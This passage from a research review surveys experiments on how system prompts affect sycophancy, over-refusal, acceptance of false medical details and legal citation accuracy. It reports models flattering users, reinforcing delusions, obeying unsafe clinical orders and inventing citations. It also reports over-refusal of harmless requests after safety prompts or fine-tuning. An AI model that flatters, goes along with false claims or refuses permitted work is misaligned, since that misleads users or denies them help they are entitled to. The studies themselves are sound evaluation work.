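The judge was one of the eight Gemini models under test, and the five people who checked its scores included Keough and three family members. A bigger problem is that Keough wrote all the prompts to tempt the model into going along with the user. A model that contradicted everyone would have scored very well, so the experiment can't show whether the short prompt also made models disagree with users who were right.

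Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used a measure that can detect such overshooting. They asked contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a hint that the user leaned toward yes or toward no. Their score is

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" when the user leans yes ÷ share of "yes" when the user leans no).

A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, 0.3 means the model said yes about twice as often when the user leaned towards yes, and a negative score means the model tended to contradict the user. On these questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B averaged about 0.65, which means they said yes more than four times as often when the user leaned towards yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06.

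Bhalla and Gligorić then added a line telling the models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. They call it a system-level instruction, although their example shows it after the question. The line reduced but did not eliminate sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it increased sycophancy in Llama. It helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest.

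A longer prompt worked better. It gave ten worked examples in which the model considered what it would answer if the user had leaned the other way, and then decided. Llama's score fell to 0.06 when users sounded certain. Claude Haiku, which already tended to contradict confident users, stayed at about −0.37, so it said yes less than half as often when the user was sure the answer was yes as when the user was sure it was no. The comparison somewhat favors the longer prompt, because it gave models room to reason, while the short instruction required them to answer in a single token.

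In *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found substantially more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions. They therefore propose turning the statement into a question. That gives the model a definite task, whereas "do not be sycophantic" leaves it to work out which parts of its answer are sycophantic.

Instructions against sycophancy can also overshoot by making models express needless doubt. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek models on questions that came with a user's false belief. In several settings, such an instruction made the models less likely to switch from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, it also made DeepSeek express uncertainty on 21.8%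 of the questions it had answered correctly without it despite the false belief, and Doubao on 20.9%.

### Resisting users and accepting corrections

A model that never changes its answer can't be misled by false claims, but it also can't learn from true ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad examined this trade-off in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), using Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right.

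The models deferred to users, but they did so much more often when the same claim came from an expert or a reference work. They also deferred more often to sources with a better stated record of accuracy. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. These results suggest that the models treated the user's claim as evidence and gave it too much weight. If they had deferred only to please the user, their behavior should have changed when the user couldn't see the answer.

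The team next added questions that the models had got wrong, each paired with a claim that pointed to the right answer. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of these claims when they came from users and 98% when they came from sources described as trustworthy, while Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 therefore ignored most of the corrections it had good reason to accept, although it looks much better than Sonnet 5 when the models are judged only by their resistance to users.

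Two system prompts against sycophancy had similar effects within each model. Both mentioned only the user, but they reduced how often the models followed other sources as well as the user, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. The rates combine true and false claims, which were equally common, so they do not show how many useful corrections the models rejected because of the prompts.

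Shapira and colleagues give more detail for two small open models. The table shows their results with no instruction and with the two system prompts, which they call reflective and assertive. Lower figures are better in the first four rows.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: none | Reflective | Assertive | Qwen2.5-7B: none | Reflective | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way when the user doubts the answer or suggests a wrong one | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% | 51.3% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
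| Gives way when the user wants a certain answer | 57.7% | 4.3% | 19.0% | 73.6% | 41.8% | 35.0% |
| Gives way when the user objects in a later message | 84.7% | 25.1% | 46.7% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 35.7% |
| Gives way when the user argues for a wrong answer | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, no pressure | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, no pressure | 62.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 20.4% |

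The prompts helped most when users only wanted a certain answer and least when users gave reasons for a wrong one. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, sometimes by more than 20 points. Accuracy hardly changed on the harder MMLU-Pro questions, so the loss depends on the test as well as the prompt.

Whether such a prompt pays depends on how often users push false claims. Let q be the share of questions that come with one. The share of final answers that are right is then roughly

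accuracy × (1 − q × share of right answers given up under pressure).

On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Llama scored 77.6% without a system prompt and gave up 58.9% of its right answers under pressure. With the reflective prompt, it scored 65.6% and gave up 17.2%. At those rates, the prompt raises the number of right answers only if users push for a wrong answer on more than about 35% of questions. Qwen would give slightly fewer right answers with the reflective prompt even if users did this on every question. These estimates are rough and leave out users who correct a model's mistake.

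Reducing sycophancy probably also reduces useful updating because the two depend partly on the same weights. In each small model they tested, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed almost the same. The team also searched separately for weights that support updating from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 were the same.

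The same difficulty arises in training. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the model abandoned correct answers 32.9 points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Training it both to keep correct answers and to correct wrong ones reduced the conflict but did not eliminate it.

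Factual agreement is only one kind of sycophancy. The reflective prompt roughly halved how often Llama gave overly positive feedback on people's work, from 49.4% to 25.3%. On open-ended personal questions, however, Llama's rate of validating users and accepting their framing was 93.7% without the prompt and 95.3% with it. An instruction against flattery that works on essays or poems may therefore not work on relationship advice.

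*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) measured what people believed after talking to a model, whereas the experiments above measured only what models wrote. Conversations with a version of GPT-4o that argued for a conspiracy theory increased belief in it, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. Prompting the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced the effect. This rule forbids persuading with false claims but lets the model agree when the facts support the user, so it may avoid some of the drawbacks of a general instruction to resist. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the result concerns deliberate persuasion, which few operators would ask for.

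### Refusing harmful requests

A safety instruction has to make a model refuse harmful requests without making it refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a request for a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal.

A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety compared system prompts with safety training. It used two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. One, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, had little safety training. The other, RealSafe-R1-8B, had gone through additional training to refuse harmful requests. The student wrote three system prompts:

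- a minimal one of a few sentences, asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless
- eight general principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy
- about thirty lines of specific rules

The student ran each model with no system prompt and with every combination of the three, making eight versions per model. The test had 200 harmful requests, 150 borderline but harmless ones, 50 difficult harmless ones and 100 MMLU-Pro questions. The student ran it three times on fresh samples.

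Each of the system prompts made the model with little safety training refuse far more harmful requests. With a suitable prompt, its refusal rate for these requests came within 5% of RealSafe's, and it wrongly refused about half as many of the difficult harmless requests as RealSafe did and a fifth to a tenth as many of the borderline ones. RealSafe refused 98% to 100% of the difficult harmless requests, and changing its system prompt had much less effect.

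The minimal prompt caused more over-refusal than the other two in the DeepSeek model, perhaps because a vague rule leaves more requests in doubt. That pattern did not recur in a follow-up with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where system prompts increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Principles produced the fewest wrong refusals of difficult requests in GPT-4o and Claude, and rules produced the fewest in Gemini.

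A system prompt can therefore achieve much of the effect of one particular kind of safety training, with fewer wrong refusals. The result is weaker evidence about safety training in general. The two main models were built on different base models, Qwen and Llama, so they differed in more than their safety training. With 50 difficult requests, a refusal rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points in a single run, which is enough to change the ranking of prompts that perform about equally well. The accuracy scores are a poor measure of how much the prompts harm performance, because the DeepSeek model often reached its length limit before giving an answer.

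The follow-up fits the finding in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses. To see why this matters, suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 60 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 1.53 |
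| Cautious prompt | 85 of 100 | 2,970 of 9,900 | 1.56 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. It is z(60%) − z(10%) in the first row and z(85%) − z(30%) in the second, where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. The cautious prompt barely improves this measure. With it, the assistant refuses 25 more harmful requests and 1,980 more harmless ones. That could be worth it for a chatbot that people might ask about weapons, but not for a homework helper. A developer who tests only harmful requests won't notice the extra refusals of harmless ones.

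### When the user disagrees with the system prompt

Training a model to prioritize the system prompt over the user's instructions, as OpenAI did in *IH-Challenge*, makes it do so more often but not always. Determined users can sometimes get a model to ignore its system instructions altogether.

A rule that system instructions outrank user instructions is less useful for disagreements about facts, because a user who writes "the answer is B" has made a claim, not given an instruction. The reflective system prompt cut the rate at which the small Llama model gave in to a plain objection from about 85% to 25%. When the user offered an argument for the wrong answer, the rate fell only from about 90% to 79%. The prompt evidently had much more effect on how the model handled insistence than on whether it examined the user's reasons.

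Language models have long been vulnerable to bad arguments. *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes a test of seven models in long conversations: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after it was repeated, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, perhaps because their training data contained fewer examples of those facts. Some alternately accepted and rejected the same false statement within one conversation.

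DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret its replies. When given a second chance, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected their errors every time. The study compared models, not instructions, so it shows how large the problem was in models from early 2025 or before, but not how much a system prompt would reduce it.

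### How an instruction loses force

As a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the model's input. A 300-word prompt makes up more than half the text after one 250-word exchange and about 6% after twenty. A smaller share does not necessarily weaken an instruction, but the added text includes the model's own replies. If the last ten replies praised the user's theory, praising it again is a natural continuation.

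In November 2026, Luthra ran experiments for *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (2026), mostly with Claude Haiku 5.5 but also with DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. Another model played a user with delusional beliefs. At the fourth turn, Luthra told the assistant to be honest. In other runs, Luthra had it assess its own conduct or told it that its replies had made the user more confident. Each intervention led the assistant to disagree openly, but the effect wore off within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the original subject.

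The models were able to identify the problem, since the assistant criticized the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them on their own, outside the conversation. Luthra's best explanation is that the earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment was small, and most of the variations used only one model.

Luthra's correction also came in the middle of the conversation. A system prompt is there before the first reply, so it might prevent the run of validating answers from starting, or its effect might fade in the same way. The test doesn't show which would happen. It does suggest that an operator could try having software repeat the rule during the conversation, and sending a user's more worrying claims to a separate copy of the model without the conversation history.

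### Older and newer models

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models in 16 scripted 12-turn conversations in which a user showed signs of delusion. All the models tended to perpetuate the delusions, enable harm and offer too little help. The paper argues that the models would probably do worse in longer, more realistic conversations.

That expectation no longer holds for every model. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) examined how a long shared history changes a model's response to delusional content. According to Futurism's *Hammer of Witches*, a news report on the study, safety eroded over long conversations in some models but seemed to improve in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A long history also gives a model more evidence that something is wrong, which these two models may have used.

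Progress has been uneven among Gemini models. Without any safety instruction, the average sycophancy score in Keough's tests rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 models to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Averaged over all three conditions, the best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. Two models of the same generation from the same company can also differ greatly, as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did. An operator can't assume that an upgrade will make an instruction against flattery unnecessary, or that the old instruction will suit the new model.

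### Scripted conversations and real ones

A script sends every model the same user messages, so researchers can compare two models or two system prompts directly. But the scripted user doesn't respond to the replies, whereas a real person whom the assistant contradicts might reconsider, get angry or close the app. Simulated users like Luthra's do react, but another model writes their messages to imitate a troubled person. Researchers can also replay real transcripts up to a certain point and have a new model write the next reply, although the earlier replies then come from a different assistant.

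Test results also depend on how researchers access the model. Most tests use the API, the connection through which programmers send text to a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the API with the ordinary chat interface in 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and found very different results. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. OpenAI's own system prompt is one of the things that can differ between the API and the chat interface, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

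Scripts also concentrate on difficult cases, so they can't show how common those cases are. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to estimate this for real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. An instruction that made Claude less agreeable everywhere would also apply to the other 91% of conversations, in which the classifier found no sycophancy.

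## Medical experiments with false or illogical information

Some of the clearest evidence that a short warning makes a model safer comes from medicine. Researchers put one false detail in a patient's notes, or write a request that assumes something untrue, without arguing for the false claim. They then count how often the model goes along with it.

### Invented details in patient notes

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes about fictional patients for *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. Each contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. The vignettes came in short and long versions with the same medical content, and physicians checked them.

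The team, based mainly at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested six models under three conditions: standard settings, an added mitigation prompt, and a temperature of 0. This produced 5,400 outputs, 300 for each model in each condition.

Suppose a vignette mentions a raised level of "serum velorin", a substance that doesn't exist. If the model explains what the raised level means or suggests a treatment for it, the team would count that elaboration on the invented detail as a hallucination.

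With standard settings, the models elaborated on the invented details in 66% of cases on average, and the mitigation prompt lowered the average to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. The other five must therefore have averaged about 69% without the prompt and 48% with it.

Setting the temperature to 0 brought no significant improvement. This may be because the most likely continuation of a note about an abnormal result is an explanation of the result, in which case removing randomness from the choice of words would only make the mistake more consistent. Short vignettes had slightly higher odds of a hallucination than long ones.

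Mount Sinai's press release *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the prompt as a one-line caution reminding the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* places this caution at the start of the prompt. Neither account specifies whether it was in a system message or at the top of the user message. In Ni's experiment with misleading notes, moving a note between those two places mattered less than moving it from before the question to after it. An operator might therefore see a similar benefit from putting the same line in a system prompt, but would need to test it.

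The warning cut the average error rate by a third, and the drop would have been smaller without GPT-4o. In the press release, a senior member of the team says the warning cut errors "nearly in half", which overstates the effect for most of the models.

### The same test on GPT-5

A follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5. The model elaborated on the false detail in 65% of cases without the mitigation prompt and 7.67% with it, which matches 195 and 23 cases out of 300.

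| | Without the warning | With the warning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six earlier models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

The warning helped GPT-5 far more than it had helped GPT-4o, but without it GPT-5 did 12 points worse than GPT-4o. The upgrade therefore helped only operators who had written the warning, and a patient who used the model without a system prompt would have been no safer than with GPT-4o, and possibly less safe. The follow-up also tested for bias by attaching 32 demographic labels to 500 emergency cases. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o on this test, and it seemed worse on several measures.

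In at least 172 of the 300 cases, GPT-5 elaborated on the detail without the warning but not with it. The warning contained no medical facts, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain those errors. Perhaps GPT-5 could have recognized the terms as doubtful but assumed by default that the user's notes were correct, and the warning made checking them part of the task.

Another possibility is that the warning made GPT-5 question every unfamiliar test or disease. Every vignette contained a false detail, so a model that did this would have scored perfectly. The experiment has the same gap as Keough's test of flattery. To measure any harm from the warning, researchers would need to count how often the model wrongly dismissed real but rare details in matching vignettes.

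Even a low false-alarm rate could matter because real notes are mostly accurate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patient notes contain an invented detail. At GPT-5's rates, the warning would stop the model from elaborating on about 57 of those details. If it also made the model wrongly question a real detail in just 0.6% of the other 9,900 notes, it would cause about 59 false alarms. The warning might still be worth adding, since a false alarm may require only a phone call to the laboratory, while an explanation of a fictitious result could lead to the wrong treatment. But a busy clinic would want to know the false-alarm rate first.

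### Unsafe orders

No published experiment seems to have repeated the vignettes, with and without the warning, on models released in 2026. The nearest equivalent is another Mount Sinai study, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), which tested responses to unsafe orders rather than invented facts. It covered 20 models, including proprietary, open and medically tuned ones. The prompt told each model that it was a hospital staff member completing a routine task, described a case, and asked it to do something unsafe, such as proceeding without a patient's consent. The model then chose among four actions, two harmful and two safe.

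The researchers also varied the pressure on the model. In some versions a senior doctor gave a direct order or promised to take the blame. Other versions included urgency, the threat of a bad evaluation or a claim that colleagues had already complied. In one version of the reminder, the model was to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if any choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

The supplement to Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* describes three types of reminder, which emphasized policy and documentation, choosing the option with less immediate risk, or checking identity and consent. Each reminder came after the pressure text and just before the answer options, so it was an instruction next to the question rather than a standing rule at the top of a conversation.

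| Cases | Harmful choices without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 501 synthetic cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 cases based on real discharge notes | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |

Most of the cases were synthetic, so the overall figures don't show how much worse the models did on the real notes. Omar and colleagues suggest that real documents are more ambiguous and that unsafe requests look more legitimate in them. The requests also differed. In the cases based on real notes, a doctor had recommended something the day before, such as a blood test, a scan or a daily laxative, and the model was asked to skip it to save work. Leaving out a laxative is less obviously dangerous than operating without consent, which may explain some of the "harmful" choices.

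Pressure had a surprisingly small effect. Without a reminder, the models made harmful choices in 14.3% of cases with no added pressure and 16.0% under a direct order from a superior. The reminder therefore reduced harmful choices more than removing the pressure would have. Most harmful choices came from the models' readiness to carry out the basic request.

The wording of the reminders probably helped, because "verify or escalate" nearly describes one of the safe answers. The counts in the supplement support this. In the synthetic cases with an order from a superior, the reminder raised the share of answers that escalated the problem from 27.5% to 41.1%. Harmful answers fell by only 4 points, so most of the increase came from answers that would otherwise have been the other safe option. In a free conversation, the model would have to think of a safe alternative itself.

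*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the reminder reduced harmful choices in 19 of the 20 models. However, when researchers ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, the answers stayed in one category in only 80.4% of these groups of ten runs. Some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices, so a hospital that tries a reminder only once on each case could easily miss a failure. Because every order in the experiment was unsafe, the results can't show whether the reminder also makes models delay legitimate orders.

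### A false premise about two names for one drug

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would write something they had the knowledge to recognize as false. The tests used pairs of brand and generic names for the same drug, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen.

They asked each model for a persuasive letter announcing that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so the advice makes no sense. Earlier tests had shown that these models could match the names almost perfectly. The researchers used 50 drugs, ranging from names that are very common in training text to much rarer ones, and compared four versions of the request:

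- the request alone
- the request with permission to refuse if it contained a logical flaw
- the request with a hint to recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering
- the request with both the permission and the hint

The additions were evidently in the same prompt as the request. The table gives the number of refusals out of 50 for the first and last versions.

| Model | Request alone | Permission and recall hint |
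|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | at least 33 |

With only permission to refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, but the Llama models' behavior hardly changed. The recall hint alone helped GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B most. The two together probably worked better because the hint brings the relevant fact into the model's input, where it can affect the rest of the answer, and the permission gives the model an acceptable alternative to writing the letter.

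A refusal is also more useful if it explains the mistake. GPT-4 and GPT-4o explained it in all 47 of their refusals. Llama-3-8B refused 33 times without identifying the flaw, up from once. Someone who receives such a refusal may still believe that the two drugs are different and look elsewhere for the letter.

The permission could go into almost any system prompt. The recall hint is harder to generalize, because the writer has to know in advance which fact the user will get wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and turned to fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. They collected the larger models' answers to requests that included both the permission and the hint, then trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B to give those answers to the same requests without either addition. As in OpenAI's training against planted instructions, this moved the effect of a prompt into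 the models' weights.

The 300 training examples covered general drugs. On 100 requests about cancer drugs outside the training set, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and it gave the right reason in 79. Llama-3-8B's refusals rose from 30 to 99, with the right reason in 70. The effect also extended to other things with two names, such as writers and their pseudonyms. Scores on ten general and biomedical benchmarks hardly changed.

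### Whether the models still answered sound requests

Chen and colleagues also wrote 20 reasonable requests to test whether the training had made the models too suspicious. Ten were about real drug safety recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration, five about real government announcements, and five about plausible reasons for canceling an event. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of the 20 and Llama-3-8B with 12.

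The paper describes this as a successful balance and reports that the models always explained their refusals by calling the request possibly unrealistic. But the models refused 25% and 40% of requests that they should have fulfilled, and they refused more often than before the training. In a drug recall, refusing to write a warning letter could do harm. The rates are imprecise because they come from only 20 requests. Those requests were also meant to resemble the flawed ones, so wrongful refusals would probably be rarer with everyday questions. The stable benchmark scores are weak evidence against wrongful refusals, because multiple-choice questions seldom lead a model to refuse.

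The researchers report no results for these 20 requests with the permission and the hint, the two additions an operator can copy into a prompt. The study therefore doesn't show how many sound requests GPT-4 or GPT-4o would have refused with them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and none reasoned at length before answering. Newer models may detect the flaw in the brand-name request without the additions, or may respond more strongly to the permission, as GPT-5 did to the Mount Sinai warning.

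### A product with a fixed system prompt

An operator or a researcher can add a warning to the system prompt and measure the result, but someone using a consumer product can't edit that prompt.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health tool for the general public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026, *Nature Medicine*) tested how urgently the tool told people to seek care. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes in 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each under 16 sets of conditions, producing 960 responses. Three physicians had independently assigned each case to one of four levels of urgency, from non-urgent to emergency.

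ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that at the extremes, the product recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases and not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Some summaries give 35% and 48% as the error rates for those two levels, but these are the percentages of cases it got right.

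It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). It did worse on emergencies such as diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) and approaching respiratory failure. In some of these cases, it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediate care.

ChatGPT Health was much more likely to recommend less urgent care when a description played down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If it had done so in 10% of cases without such a description, it would have done so in about 57% of cases with one. This result closely resembles those of the experiments with false details, but real patients often play down their symptoms, and they don't label the remark as possibly inaccurate. ChatGPT Health also showed messages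 offering crisis support inconsistently in cases involving suicidal thoughts. The team found no significant effect of race or gender.

The experiment varied the patients but not the product's instructions, so it measures how safe the whole system was in early 2026. It doesn't show whether the system prompt, the model or something else caused the errors. A line such as "patients often understate their symptoms" might have helped, but only OpenAI could have added it to the system prompt.

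A smaller experiment suggests that framing can affect judgments of urgency. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (2026) gave one model 80 fictional cases under three prompts, written as if for a patient, a general physician and an orthopedic specialist. The model did consistently well on non-urgent cases. On urgent ones, the patient version produced the highest rate of safety-critical errors, mostly because the model failed to recognize the urgency. A prompt written for patients is an obvious choice for a consumer health app, and patients are the least able to notice such errors.

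Altered hidden instructions can also make medical advice more harmful. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* both investigate this danger.

### From one planted error to patient care

A model has at least some chance of noticing an invented disease, because the name should be absent from its training text. But most errors in real records look normal, such as a real drug at the wrong dose or a genuine test result that belongs to another patient. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study of errors more like these, which put more than a million prompts to nine models. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the researchers took real discharge summaries and inserted one false recommendation into each, such as telling a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk.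 The models often repeated the false advice. Because this advice uses only familiar words, a warning about unknown terms might not help models catch it.

True information can also mislead models. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) tested 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians and found that a clearly labeled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. An instruction to watch for inaccurate details doesn't obviously apply to an advertisement whose statements are all true.

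A hallucination rate also gives every error the same weight. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things, so when they tested five models on orthodontic questions, they sorted errors by severity as well as counting them. The drop from 66% to 44% would overstate a warning's benefit if the warning removed many trivial elaborations but left the dangerous errors, and understate it if the dangerous errors went first.

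Resisting a false detail is only a small part of diagnosis. A model can ignore an imaginary "serum velorin" result and still miss the patient's heart attack. It can also recommend the right treatment after explaining that result at length. ChatGPT Health's errors in emergencies involved real conditions rather than invented ones. None of these experiments tracked patient outcomes, which depend partly on whether a clinician notices an error before acting on it.

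## Tests that add independent sources, chiefly in legal research

A warning in a prompt can make a model doubt a fact, but without outside sources the model can check it only against what it learned in training. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models, working offline, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models answered "no" in 82% to 88% of cases, and even when they correctly answered "yes", their reasons were often wrong. A retraction usually comes after publication, so the article itself rarely mentions it. An instruction to be careful can't supply that missing information, but a lookup in a current database would.

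The models very rarely made the opposite mistake. Thelwall found only 55 false claims of retraction in a check of 34,070 sound articles. The models answered "not retracted" almost by default, which is right for most articles but wrong for retracted ones.

A source supplies the missing fact and gives the reader something to check the answer against. Asking the same model to recheck its answer does neither, because the second answer comes from the same weights and can repeat the mistake. A different model is more independent, since it may make different mistakes, but it doesn't give the reader a document to open.

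### From question to citation

Retrieval usually has four steps, and each can fail:

1. Search: Software looks through a collection of documents for text related to the question. Keyword methods such as BM25 score passages by the words they share with the question. Embedding methods such as E5 turn both into lists of numbers and look for similar meanings. Either can miss the right passage, and neither can find a document that the collection lacks.
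2. Selection: The software passes the highest-ranked passages to the model, often about five. A passage on a similar but inapplicable rule can push out the one that matters.
3. Answering: The model writes an answer from the passages. It may misread them, add claims from its own memory, or accept a false assumption in the question.
4. Citation: The model attaches sources to its claims. A source can be genuine and still not support the claim.

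Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, give an example of a wrong answer that looks sound at every step. A user has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days in an ordinary civil case, but the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A system that retrieves only the first paragraph can say "yes" and cite a real, current and relevant rule, which would satisfy an instruction to cite its sources. A user who reads that answer on day 40 might give up an appeal that is still open.

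Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight types of failure, of which invented sources are only one. An answer can also present a dissenting opinion as the law, apply a rule from another jurisdiction, or rely on a rule that is no longer in force. They argue that evaluators should ask whether the source supports the claim for this user's facts, court and date. A blanket refusal also fails their test, because it withholds information the law supports. They wrote the sample answers in their pilot by hand, so the pilot doesn't show how often real systems fail in these ways.

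Lawyers' filings contain such errors too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a 2025 brief that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision. According to the brief, the court had emphasized that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the decision contains nothing on that point. The citation would have passed a check that the case exists, and a reader who knew roughly what the case was about might also have accepted it.

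### Error rates in legal research

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarizes the two early evaluations that serve as the usual reference points. In a 2024 study, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries. A 2025 study found rates of 17% to 33% for commercial research tools with retrieval, including some that their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. The lower rates suggest that retrieval helps, but they don't show how much, because the figures come from separate studies.

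Newer models don't always make fewer citation errors. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number. The hallucination rate fell from about 25% in early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 GPT-4o release, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. These are minimum figures, because a real case cited for the wrong point counted as correct.

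Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so readers have more to check. Obscure cases alone can't explain the later rise in errors, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and one of them had the lowest error rate. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the result doesn't show how today's models would perform.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) measures how much error remains when a system answers from retrieved legal text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli combined two search methods with four models. Their benchmark had 149 questions on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. A legal expert then wrote 142 more, half on each. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

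| Search method and model | GDPR, benchmark | Civil code, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
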